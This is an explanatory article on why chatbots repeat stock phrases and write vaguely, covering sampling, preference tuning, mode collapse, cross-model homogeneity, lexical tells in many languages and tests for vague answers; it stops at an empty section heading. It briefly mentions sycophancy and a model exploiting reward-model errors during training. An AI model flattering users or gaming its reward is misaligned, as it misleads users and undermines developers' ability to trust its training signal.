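# Repetition and vagueness in the writing of large language models: the evidence and the rival explanations

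## What the two habits are and how a chatbot comes to write as it does

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time. People regularly complain about two habits in their writing. One is repetition, or using the same phrases, images and sentence patterns for different users and on unrelated subjects. The other is vagueness, or giving a general statement when the user needed a specific one.

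A short invented answer shows both. Suppose a gardener writes that some tomato seedlings have grown tall and pale and keep falling over, and asks what to do. The chatbot replies:

> Great question! Raising healthy seedlings isn't just about water, it's about balance. Many factors can affect how a young plant develops, and the right approach depends on your situation. With a little patience and care, your tomatoes will thrive.

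The repetition is in the first two sentences. "Great question!" and the pattern "isn't just about X, it's about Y" could also open an answer about mortgages. The last two sentences are vague because they apply to almost any plant with almost any problem. The answer leaves out light, even though too little light is the usual reason seedlings stretch.

A stock phrase, or verbal tic, is a wording or sentence pattern that a model uses often, with little regard to whether the context calls for it. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review covering eight developers, gives nearly the same definition but adds that establishing a tic takes repeated observations, across comparable contexts or within a long conversation. A single "Great question!", as in the tomato answer, would not be enough.

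Unearned praise is also close to sycophancy, which is agreement, praise or validation that the facts do not warrant. Wu and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from repetition, since a model can flatter someone in a single sentence and can repeat stock phrases while correcting a false claim.

### Kinds of repetition, and what counts as vague

A loop is repetition inside one text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes, using a method that searches for the most probable continuation. The output was soon repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. Loops have reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping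 if some run of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. With no randomness in the choice of words, one small model looped in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics problems, against 4% for the larger model whose output it was trained on. More randomness removed most of the looping.

Readers can spot a loop in a single text, but they can recognize a stock phrase only by comparing many answers. A model that never loops can still open half its answers the same way.

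Homogeneity between models means that different models give closely similar answers to the same open question. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which compared more than 70 models, treats this separately from the similarity among one model's own answers. It is hard to measure because any two competent answers to the same question have a good deal in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Against a stricter baseline, much of the apparent homogeneity was similarity expected of any answers to the same prompt, though some homogeneity remained.

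Vagueness is the use of broad statements that would fit many topics in place of specific ones that answer the question. People often confuse it with hedging, which means weakening a claim with words such as "may" or "often". But a hedged claim can be specific. A gardener who reads "The seedlings may be short of light" can act on it and find out whether it was wrong. Vagueness also differs from brevity and simplicity. "Move the lamp closer" is short and simple but answers the question, and a long answer full of botanical terms can still be vague.

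### How a model picks its next word

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, usually by drawing at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word answer takes several hundred draws, each of which depends on all the earlier ones.

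Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $t$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that at temperature 1 an answer can begin with "Great" (60%), "Seedlings" (30%) or "Light" (10%). At temperature 0.5 the figures become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. The order of the candidates stays the same throughout, and as the temperature approaches zero the software simply takes the top token every time.

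In experiments with GPT-2, Holtzman and colleagues found that the most probable long texts were often generic as well as repetitive, so searching for the most likely wording produced early versions of both habits. Sampling from the unaltered probabilities had the opposite fault of producing nonsense. Tens of thousands of unlikely tokens each have a tiny chance of being picked, but together they are picked often enough to derail a passage.

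### From base model to assistant

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. Later arguments over the two habits are largely about which stage causes them.

In pretraining, a network reads a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token. The result is called a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given a prompt beginning "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and plant breeders' rights, and ended with what kind of calendar year 2009 had been.

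In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions paired with good answers, and it learns to imitate the answers. This teaches it the format of a reply and the style of the example answers. Some of those examples may be synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote.

Preference tuning then moves the model towards answers that people, or other models standing in for them, rated higher. Usually, the model writes two answers to one prompt and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard assumption that the probability of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of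 1 means that about 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer. The reward model learns whatever influenced the raters' choices, including any typicality bias, a tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts.

Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, which makes it an obvious possible cause of stylistic faults. He also lists a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome, such as whether a mathematics answer matches the known one or code passes its tests. Developers combine these methods over many rounds to produce an assistant model, so the line between before and after preference tuning can be less clear in a commercial product than in a diagram.

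### What preference tuning maximises

Pushing the reward model's score as high as possible would be a mistake. The reward model is only an approximation of the raters, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model trained on the score alone may exploit its errors. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the model they started with. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, slightly simplified, training looks for the model that achieves

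$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer to it. The model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the reference model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, gives it with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the answers that the model in training writes to them.

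KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old. It is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. The objective averages this over prompts too. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes the divergence, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

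This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. The term $Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. $\pi^{*}$ is the best choice because substituting it into the objective turns the objective, for each prompt, into a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^{*}$. A divergence is never negative and is zero when the two are equal, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$.

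If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta$ is 0.1, and about 7.4 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.05. Two answers with the same score keep their original ratio of probabilities. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, but the values used in practice can be very small. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising this kind of training, reports 0.001 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The formula describes perfect optimisation, which an actual training run may not reach.

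Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this solution. DPO has the same objective but uses no separate reward model. It trains directly on the rated pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. They say the KL penalty not only guards against reward-model errors but also preserves variety and prevents "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers".

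### Where "mode collapse" comes from

The term "mode collapse" began with image generators. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a second network that tries to tell those images from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the design, warned that the generator might map too many random inputs to the same output, and called this "the Helvetica scenario". By the time of the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the usual name was mode collapse. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) traces the name to generators that cover only some of the peaks in the real data. The tutorial describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. In partial collapse, many images might share a colour theme or show one dog from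 several angles.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture about OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was an influential early use of the term "mode collapse" for language models. The model showed both habits when asked "are bugs real?" It gave nearly the same reply each time, to the effect that there is no one answer and individuals must decide for themselves. The model often put more than 99% of the probability on a single token. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, because a token with 99% of the probability against a single rival still has about 96% at that temperature. At 1.9 the text became incoherent before it became usefully varied.

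*Mysteries of mode collapse* first attributed the behaviour of text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most common form of preference tuning, and named that method in its title. A correction at the top of the post now cites several credible sources that the model was never trained that way. The behaviour was real, but many people had guessed at its cause.

People have since used the term more loosely. Gwern's note *Generative AI mode collapse* applies it to almost any loss of diversity or creativity after a model's later training, even a recognisable house style in images. In the stricter sense, a model has collapsed when it gives a few likely answers nearly all the time, although it could produce many acceptable ones. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that developers can miss this because each answer scores well when a judge reads it alone, and the fault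 appears only across a whole set of answers.

### Counting a stock phrase

Wu and colleagues propose two measures. For a pattern $p$ and a set of $N$ answers from one model, in one language and subject area,

$$I_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in answer } i\} \qquad\quad U_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in answer } i\}\,A_{i,p}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, so $I_p$ is the share of answers that contain the pattern. $A_{i,p}$ equals 1 when a judge finds at least one occurrence of the pattern in answer $i$ unnecessary or inappropriate, so $U_p$ is the share of all answers with an unwarranted occurrence. A program can compute $I_p$, but $U_p$ requires someone to read the answers in context.

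Suppose a chatbot answers 200 gardening questions and uses the "isn't just X, it's Y" pattern in 60 of the answers. Judges find it unwarranted in 33 of those. Then $I_p$, the share of answers containing the pattern, is 30%, and $U_p$, the share in which it is unwarranted, is 16.5%. Whether 30% is a lot depends on how people write in the same situation, so suppose experienced gardeners on a forum have answered the same questions.

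| | Chatbot | Gardeners |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing the pattern | 60 of 200 (30%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Total occurrences | 90 | 18 |
| Average length of an answer | 400 words | 100 words |
| Occurrences per 1,000 words | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The share of answers containing the pattern is nearly four times as high for the chatbot as for the gardeners, but its rate per thousand words is only a quarter higher. Most of the gap in the first figure comes from length, since a longer answer has more room for any pattern to appear. Readers do meet the pattern more often in the chatbot's answers, but a study that reported the share without the lengths would mislead. The choice of human text matters as much. Encyclopedia articles follow other conventions, so a comparison with them would have reflected those conventions more than the chatbot's habits.

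*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of this kind for the Mandarin version of the pattern, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). One of the paper's examples illustrates its test of whether a use is warranted. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is warranted when the user has just reported that a faster CPU did not help. It is unneeded when nobody had mentioned the CPU, or when the answer has already ruled it out.

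In 5,285 answers from five commercial models, the pattern appeared 2.5 to 9.2 times as often per 10,000 characters as in a set of human texts. Of 307 uses that the team examined in context, 52.8% were correct but unneeded and only 1.3% were wrong. Counting per 10,000 characters controls for length, but the comparison is loose because the human texts, which included exam solutions and student essays, answered different prompts. People also use the pattern needlessly. Of the 33 human uses, 11 were unneeded, though that sample is too small to show how much people and models differ.

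## The same phrases across answers, models, languages and speakers

Peng and colleagues could count the Mandarin "not X, but Y" because they knew which words to look for. Many complaints about chatbots are broader. Someone who asks several times for a slogan, a metaphor or a story may get the same idea each time in slightly different words, even after switching to a rival company's product, and counting phrases would miss most of this repetition.

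*Artificial Hivemind* measured this broader sameness on real user requests. The team took 37,426 short English requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o to sort them. GPT-4o labelled 26,070 as open, meaning that many different answers would do. About 58% of those were for some kind of creative writing. However, the similarity figures come from only 100 of the open questions, which people had checked to confirm they were open.

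### Fifty answers to one question

The main results cover 25 of the study's more than 70 models. Each model answered each question 50 times at temperature 1, with a sampling rule that excludes the least likely tokens. The 25 models produced 125,000 answers in total.

To compare the answers, the team used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score for two such lists is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. For $n$ answers to one question, with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the average similarity is

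$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

With 50 answers, the average runs over 1,225 pairs.

The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in about 44%, where a case is one model answering one question. To get more variety, the team then raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p sampling, which keeps the text readable by dropping any token whose probability is too small compared with that of the most likely one. Near-duplicates became rarer, but 61.2% of the pairs still scored above 0.8.

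A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret on its own, because a shared question already makes answers similar. Pairs drawn at random from all the answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Schaeffer and colleagues objected to using them as a baseline. The revised *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs only as a reference for the scale. Its figures don't show how similar 50 people's answers to the same question would be.

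### Different models, similar answers

Comparing the similarity between models with the similarity within one model avoids some of this trouble, because the answers are to the same question and its topic raises both scores. If each model produced distinct ideas, answers from different models should be much less alike than answers from a single model. They were only somewhat less alike, and the average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's qwen-max, which is also Chinese, and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

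The best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". The 25 models wrote 1,250 answers, and when the team plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional chart, the points fell into two groups. The larger group described time as a river and the smaller one as a weaver. Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions discards most of their detail, so the chart can't show that the answers contained only two ideas. Many people would think of a river first, so the repetition of the less obvious weaver is more surprising.

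Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked for a short description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising". They also shared "with bold, eye-catching", though the request itself included the word "bold". Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey", but this is weaker evidence of convergence across the industry because both models come from the same company.

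The team also took the 50 most similar answers to each question and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about 8. If the models' answers didn't overlap, all 50 could come from a single model, and if the models were interchangeable, the 50 would come from about 22 models by chance. So the models overlap a good deal but are still some way from interchangeable.

### How similar models can still be easy to tell apart

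Despite their similarity, these texts are easy to trace to the model that wrote them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. On texts it had not seen in training, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Both results can hold because a classifier can add up many small differences that barely affect an average similarity score. It could tell two models apart even if both compared time to a river. Suppose that model A uses a certain word in 30% of its answers and model B uses it in 15%. Guessing the model from that word alone will be right less than 60% of the time. But if there are 20 such words and they occur independently, counting how many appear in an answer identifies the model about 80% of the time. With 100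 such words, the figure passes 95%. Real words don't occur independently, so a real classifier needs more of them, but a long answer has plenty.

Sun and colleagues trace the differences mainly to how often each model uses particular words. But word choice can't be the whole explanation, because the patterns survived when another model rewrote, summarised or translated the texts, and a translation replaces nearly every word. Some of the differences must therefore be in content, such as which points each model includes. Two models could give the same main idea and still differ consistently in the supporting details.

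People who ask several chatbots an open question to get variety may get the same idea from several of them. The answers will probably still differ in style, and a reader who knows the models well may be able to tell which model wrote which.

### Each model's own phrases, and how they change

A model's own stock of phrases is much of what makes it recognisable. The largest recent count comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that sells search-engine optimisation and so has a commercial interest in AI writing. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human-written web articles from before ChatGPT with 10,000 articles on the same topics from each of nine models. In looser comparisons, a model may seem to overuse a word simply because it wrote about a different subject, and matching the topics removes this problem. Graphite has released the data.

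In this study, a "tell" is a word, phrase or pattern that appears disproportionately often in a model's articles. The team found nearly 13,000 tells, 65% of which belonged to only one family of models. GPT-6 Astra used corrections, such as "rather than" and "not simply", about 12 times as often as the human writers. Claude Opus 5 used "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often as the human writers. Gemini 3.1 Pro used intensifiers, such as "absolutely" and "highly", 13 times as often as the human writers, and it often used formal transitions such as "furthermore".

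A phrase that people rarely write can have a huge multiple and still be fairly rare in the model's text. If a phrase appeared in 2 of 10,000 human articles and 164 of 10,000 model articles, the ratio would be 82, but more than 98% of the model's articles would not contain it. A reader would notice a common phrase sooner, even at a much smaller multiple.

The figure of 12 also covers a wide category of phrases. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), an academic study of the same kind of contrast in research papers, treats Graphite's work as the closest earlier evidence of this tendency in models. It notes that the category includes "rather than" and "does not" as well as "not just" and "not simply". Many sentences with "does not" are ordinary denials that don't correct anyone. The comparison is still consistent because the team counted the same words in both sets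 of articles, but the figure can't be read as a count of "not X, but Y".

Druck also compared successive versions. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 45% of the tells that the team found across the two models appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Some habits are odder and more short-lived, such as the frequent mentions of goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

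The well-known tells are becoming less common. Astra uses the em dash 88% less often than the human writers, and a group of well-known tells, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often. Across the three families, the average strength of 11 well-known tells fell by between 21% and 50%. One possible reason is that developers act against habits that people mock, but some decline would probably have happened anyway. Words become famous tells because an older model used them heavily, and if each version has its own habits, almost any list based on old models will fit new ones less well.

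Comparing the whole vocabulary is a better test, and there the trend is mixed. Claude Opus 5's overall distribution of words was closer to human writing than Claude Opus 4's. GPT-6 Astra's was further from human writing than GPT-4.1's, and slightly further than Sol's. By this measure, someone who searched for em dashes and "delve" would wrongly conclude that the GPT models had come to write more like humans.

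All of these counts come from web articles. A model that writes "furthermore" in an article may never use it when answering a question about tomato seedlings.

### The same pattern in different kinds of writing

Some evidence suggests that the kind of writing matters a great deal. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted "not X, but Y" and its close relatives in English. Epanorthosis is the Greek name for a speaker's correction of something just said, a device that Cicero used. Three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) wrote the model texts, from prompts that asked for a genre and never mentioned the device. The human texts included Wikipedia entries, Stack Exchange answers, Conan Doyle's fiction and speeches by American presidents.

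The table gives occurrences per 10,000 words. The final column is the probability of a gap at least that large if the labels "human" and "model" made no difference. Boggia estimated this probability by shuffling the labels 5,000 times.

| Genre | Human | Claude | Claude ÷ human | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
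| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

In speeches, the models used the pattern about twice as often as the human orators. The two larger models account for the difference. Sonnet's rate was 37 and Opus's was 46, while the small Haiku matched the human rate of 15. In informal answers, the models used the pattern only about a fifth as often as people did. Boggia thinks models misjudge where the pattern belongs, using it too much when addressing an imagined audience and too little where a person would casually correct themselves.

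The evidence for that reading is thin, as Boggia acknowledges. With seven separate tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30% if no real difference exists. A strict correction would require a probability below about 0.007, and neither result is close to that. The samples are also small, with 17 passages of model oratory and 19 of human oratory. Most of the human speeches and essays are more than a century old, so part of any gap may be a difference between periods.

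The counting method may also distort both results. Boggia checked an Italian version of the detector against passages that people had labelled by hand. Its flags were correct 82% of the time in model text but only 17% of the time in human text, because people use the same words in many sentences that correct nothing. If the English detector erred at the same rates, the human figures would be far too high. Scaling both sides down to match would raise the overuse in speeches from twofold to roughly elevenfold, and Claude's rate in informal answers from a fifth of the human rate to about three quarters. This adjustment is crude, since error rates probably differ by language and genre and a detector also misses cases. But it suggests that the overuse in speeches is the safer finding, and that the underuse in informal answers may come largely from the detector.

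### The habits in Chinese

Peng and colleagues' counts show that a habit English readers mock has a close counterpart in Mandarin. Of the models' uses of the Mandarin pattern, 24.1% rejected an idea that nothing in the context had raised, compared with 12.1% of the human uses. The gap was smaller for corrections that repeated a point the text had already settled, which made up 28.0% of the models' uses and 21.2% of the human uses. The first gap depends on a handful of human examples. A Claude model made the first round of judgments, which the team then audited, and its labels may not match readers' judgments of when the pattern is necessary.

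Other Chinese habits have no obvious English equivalent. Wilkins, in *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*, cites a Wired report by Zeyi Yang on ChatGPT's frequent use of the sentence 我会稳稳地接住你, literally "I will catch you steadily". The sentence signals a willingness to talk about the user's feelings, but ChatGPT produces it in reply to ordinary questions. It became a meme in China, with pictures of ChatGPT as a giant airbag to break someone's fall. The article doesn't count how often the sentence appears, but a joke like this only works if many people have seen the phrase themselves.

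Wilkins reports the explanation that raters prefer familiar phrasing, which is typicality bias, although the article calls it "mode collapse". Max Spero, who runs the AI-writing detector Pangram, adds that developers can reward a phrase for being good but don't know how to teach a model that the same phrase stops being good on its tenth appearance.

Another explanation, best supported by a different set of phrases, is that models translate English too literally when they write Chinese. *晕…这年头还有说人话的AI不* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese technology article whose title asks whether any AI still talks like a human being, collects complaints about the reports that coding models write when they finish a task. One example is 单腿哑火, roughly "single leg misfires", which a commenter traced to the English "one leg is dead". Programmers sometimes call each of two parallel or backup paths a leg, so the phrase makes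 sense in English but baffles a Chinese reader. The article also complains that models keep describing things as biting people, but doesn't explain why they do. This may be the same kind of error, since English-speaking programmers say that a mistake will come back to bite someone.

Translation cannot explain every repeated phrase, though. Wilkins also mentions 砍一刀, an appeal to help cut a price, which must have reached the model through Chinese text because it comes from advertising by the Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo. "I will catch you steadily" may be a stiff translation of the comfort that chatbots offer in English, a Chinese phrase that raters happened to like, or both. Testing these explanations would require looking for the phrase in the Chinese training text and in the model's output before and after preference tuning.

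### The same ideas in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, applied one method to languages from Icelandic to Tamil, which gives a better idea of how general the problem is than anecdotes from one language can. Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences per language from 2020 and 2021 news text, before ChatGPT, and split each sentence roughly in half. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, continued the first half, and the journalist's own second half served as the human version. Because both continuations follow the same opening words, differences in topic have very little effect on the comparison.

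For each word, the study counts how many continuations contain it, looking at a stretch of 12 tokens in each. If $c_M$ is the count for the model and $c_H$ the count for the human text, and the two sets are the same size, the score is

$$\mathrm{LPR} = \log\frac{c_M + \tfrac12}{c_H + \tfrac12}$$

The halves prevent division by zero when no journalist used the word. A score of zero means equal use, and a positive score means the model uses the word more. In English, forms of "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human continuations and 5,180 of the model's, which gives a score of 5.75. "Additionally" scored higher, at 6.74, with 421 appearances in the model's text and none in the journalists'.

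The lists of overused words are similar across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Nouns for importance, significance or priority made the list in 20 languages, and adjectives such as "innovative" or "groundbreaking" in 18. In a separate test with embeddings, English words from the top of the list had closer matches in the other languages' lists (average similarity 0.730) than randomly chosen English words did (0.668).

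Juzek also shows how embeddings can go wrong. The Dutch *beklemtonen* is a direct translation of "emphasize", but the embedding gave the pair a similarity of only 0.47. *Afwerken*, which means "to finish", scored 0.65. The study therefore also translated the top words and had people look through them. Similarity scores are imprecise, although embeddings probably have more trouble with single words than with whole answers.

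These numbers exaggerate how often a user would meet each word, because the software ran at temperature 0. If a model gave "emphasizing" a 51% chance at some point in a sentence, it would write that word every time at temperature 0 and about half the time at temperature 1. The method should still find the words that the model tends to use. News is also a narrow genre in which people often stress the importance of something. Juzek repeated the analysis with other versions and families of models and found the lists robust, so one small model's quirks are unlikely to explain them.

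The habits appear across the 34 languages, but this finding doesn't establish why. A model could apply preferences learned in English to its Romanian and Korean. Raters in many countries could like the same earnest tone, or training text in many languages could already contain that tone, especially if earlier models wrote some of the text.

### People who pick up the phrases

Some of the phrases are now spreading to people. Juzek compared how often the 20 most overused words in each of 34 languages appeared in news before and after ChatGPT's release. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8, with an average rise of 15.1%. A comparison set of words, which the model and the journalists had used equally often, fell by an average of 4.5%. The largest increases were 88.9% in Romanian and 70.8% in German. In 10 languages with records back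 to 2012, the rise after 2022 was larger than the shifts of earlier years, but smaller than the jumps other researchers have reported in English scientific papers.

When "emphasize" appears in a news story, the journalist may have picked it up from a chatbot, or a chatbot may have written the sentence. Unscripted speech is better evidence, because the speakers choose their own words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched 737,083 hours of conversation from more than 800,000 podcast episodes, which they had screened for unscripted speech. Words typical of ChatGPT, including "delve", "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common.

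Words come into fashion for many reasons, so a rise in their use after ChatGPT's release may have another cause. The team therefore used a synthetic control, which combines other series of data to estimate what would have happened without the release. They treat the difference between that estimate and what people actually said as ChatGPT's effect. The result depends on how good the estimate is, and an unrelated trend that began at the same time could be mistaken for ChatGPT's effect.

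In a preregistered experiment with 496 people, participants began to use a chatbot's words after a short exchange with it, and the effect outlasted a task meant to distract them. People pick up words from anyone they talk to, so they would be expected to pick up a chatbot's words too. But the scale is new, because hundreds of millions of people talk with models from a few companies, and those models share many writing habits.

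The spread of these words also complicates the measurements. If people use "delve" more often because of chatbots, models will look closer to human writing when compared with recent human text than with text from 2021. Druck and Juzek both avoid this by taking their human text from before ChatGPT. That solution will work less well over time, because text from 2021 lacks the new subjects and words that people have since taken up for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

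## The evidence that chatbots write vaguely

The evidence on vagueness is less direct than the evidence on repetition. A program can count how often "furthermore" appears, but it can't detect a fluent, uninformative answer by searching for particular words. Much of the evidence on vagueness therefore comes from studies of related problems, such as business advice that takes little account of the business.

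### Three tests for vagueness

Suppose a cyclist has just fitted a new chain and asks why it skips under hard pedalling. Here is an invented reply of the vague kind:

> Chain problems can be frustrating, especially after fitting new parts. Many factors, including wear, adjustment and riding conditions, can affect how a bicycle performs. Regular maintenance and a careful inspection will help you find the cause and keep the bicycle running smoothly.

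And here is a specific rewrite, also 42 words long:

> The rear sprockets are probably worn out. Their teeth wore down along with the old chain, so a new chain rides up over them when you pedal hard. If it skips only on the sprockets you use most, I'd replace the whole set.

The simplest test for vagueness is to change the subject and see whether the sentences still make sense. If "boiler" replaces "chain" and "bicycle", and "water quality" replaces "riding conditions", the vague reply becomes equally sensible advice about a heating system. The rewrite stops making sense because it mentions sprockets, which a boiler doesn't have. Early neural dialogue systems often replied "I don't know", an extreme failure of this test because it fits almost any question.

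Another test is to count the checkable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false. The rewrite makes four: the sprockets are worn, their teeth wore down with the old chain, a new chain rides up over worn teeth under load, and a new set will cure a skip that occurs only on the most-used sprockets. The vague reply arguably makes one, that wear, adjustment and riding conditions affect performance. With $C$ claims in $W$ words, the density per hundred words is

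$$D = 100\,\frac{C}{W}$$

which gives 9.5 for the rewrite and 2.4 for the vague reply. But someone could fairly split that one claim into three, which would raise the vague reply's density to 7.1 without telling the cyclist anything more. Counts from different people are comparable only if they agree on how to divide a sentence and whether to include claims that nobody would dispute.

The last test is how deeply the text treats the question. The cyclist wants to know why the chain skips. The rewrite names a cause, explains how it makes the chain skip, gives a way to check for it and recommends a repair. The vague reply recommends an inspection without mentioning what to look for.

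A text can pass one or two of these tests and still be useless. "Hans Renold patented the roller chain in 1880" would make no sense in a text about a boiler and is easy to check, but it doesn't help the cyclist. None of the tests measures accuracy, since an invented statistic is as specific as a real one.

### What editors notice

Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, which volunteers wrote to help find undisclosed chatbot text in the encyclopedia, describes the change-of-subject problem almost exactly when it criticizes generic statements that "could equally apply to many topics". In its main illustration, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry", which is both less specific and more exaggerated.

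The guide also includes real passages. A draft about an early German aircraft engine said that the engine had seen little use but that it "contributes to the broader history of early aviation engineering", which is true of every early aircraft engine. Another edit, to the article on the town of Bacnotan, described a change in the spelling of the town's name under Spanish rule as a sign of the community's enduring resistance.

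This evidence comes from editors' experience rather than measurement. Literary Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing* quotes the guide's description of itself as a catalogue of patterns from "many thousands of instances". But editors found these passages while cleaning up articles and would probably have missed a careful, specific paragraph from a chatbot, so the guide can't show how common the fault is. According to the guide, many of the same features also appear in human editorials, blogs and fan fiction.

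The journalist Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy programme, makes a similar complaint in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. Mahadevan says the giveaway is "a lot of words that don't say anything". This is also an opinion, but Mahadevan reads a lot of news copy.

A count of rhetorical devices offers some indirect support. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found an average of 7.13 tricolons, or groups of three parallel items, in texts by language models and 3.73 in texts by human experts. The paper interprets the extra ones as filler. Length alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because longer texts would also tend to have more rhetorical questions, and the models' texts had fewer (2.28 against 5.55). But a tricolon can also be informative. "Wear, adjustment and riding conditions" is padding in the reply about the chain,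 but it would be a good answer to someone who asked what shortens a chain's life.

### Business advice that barely depends on the business

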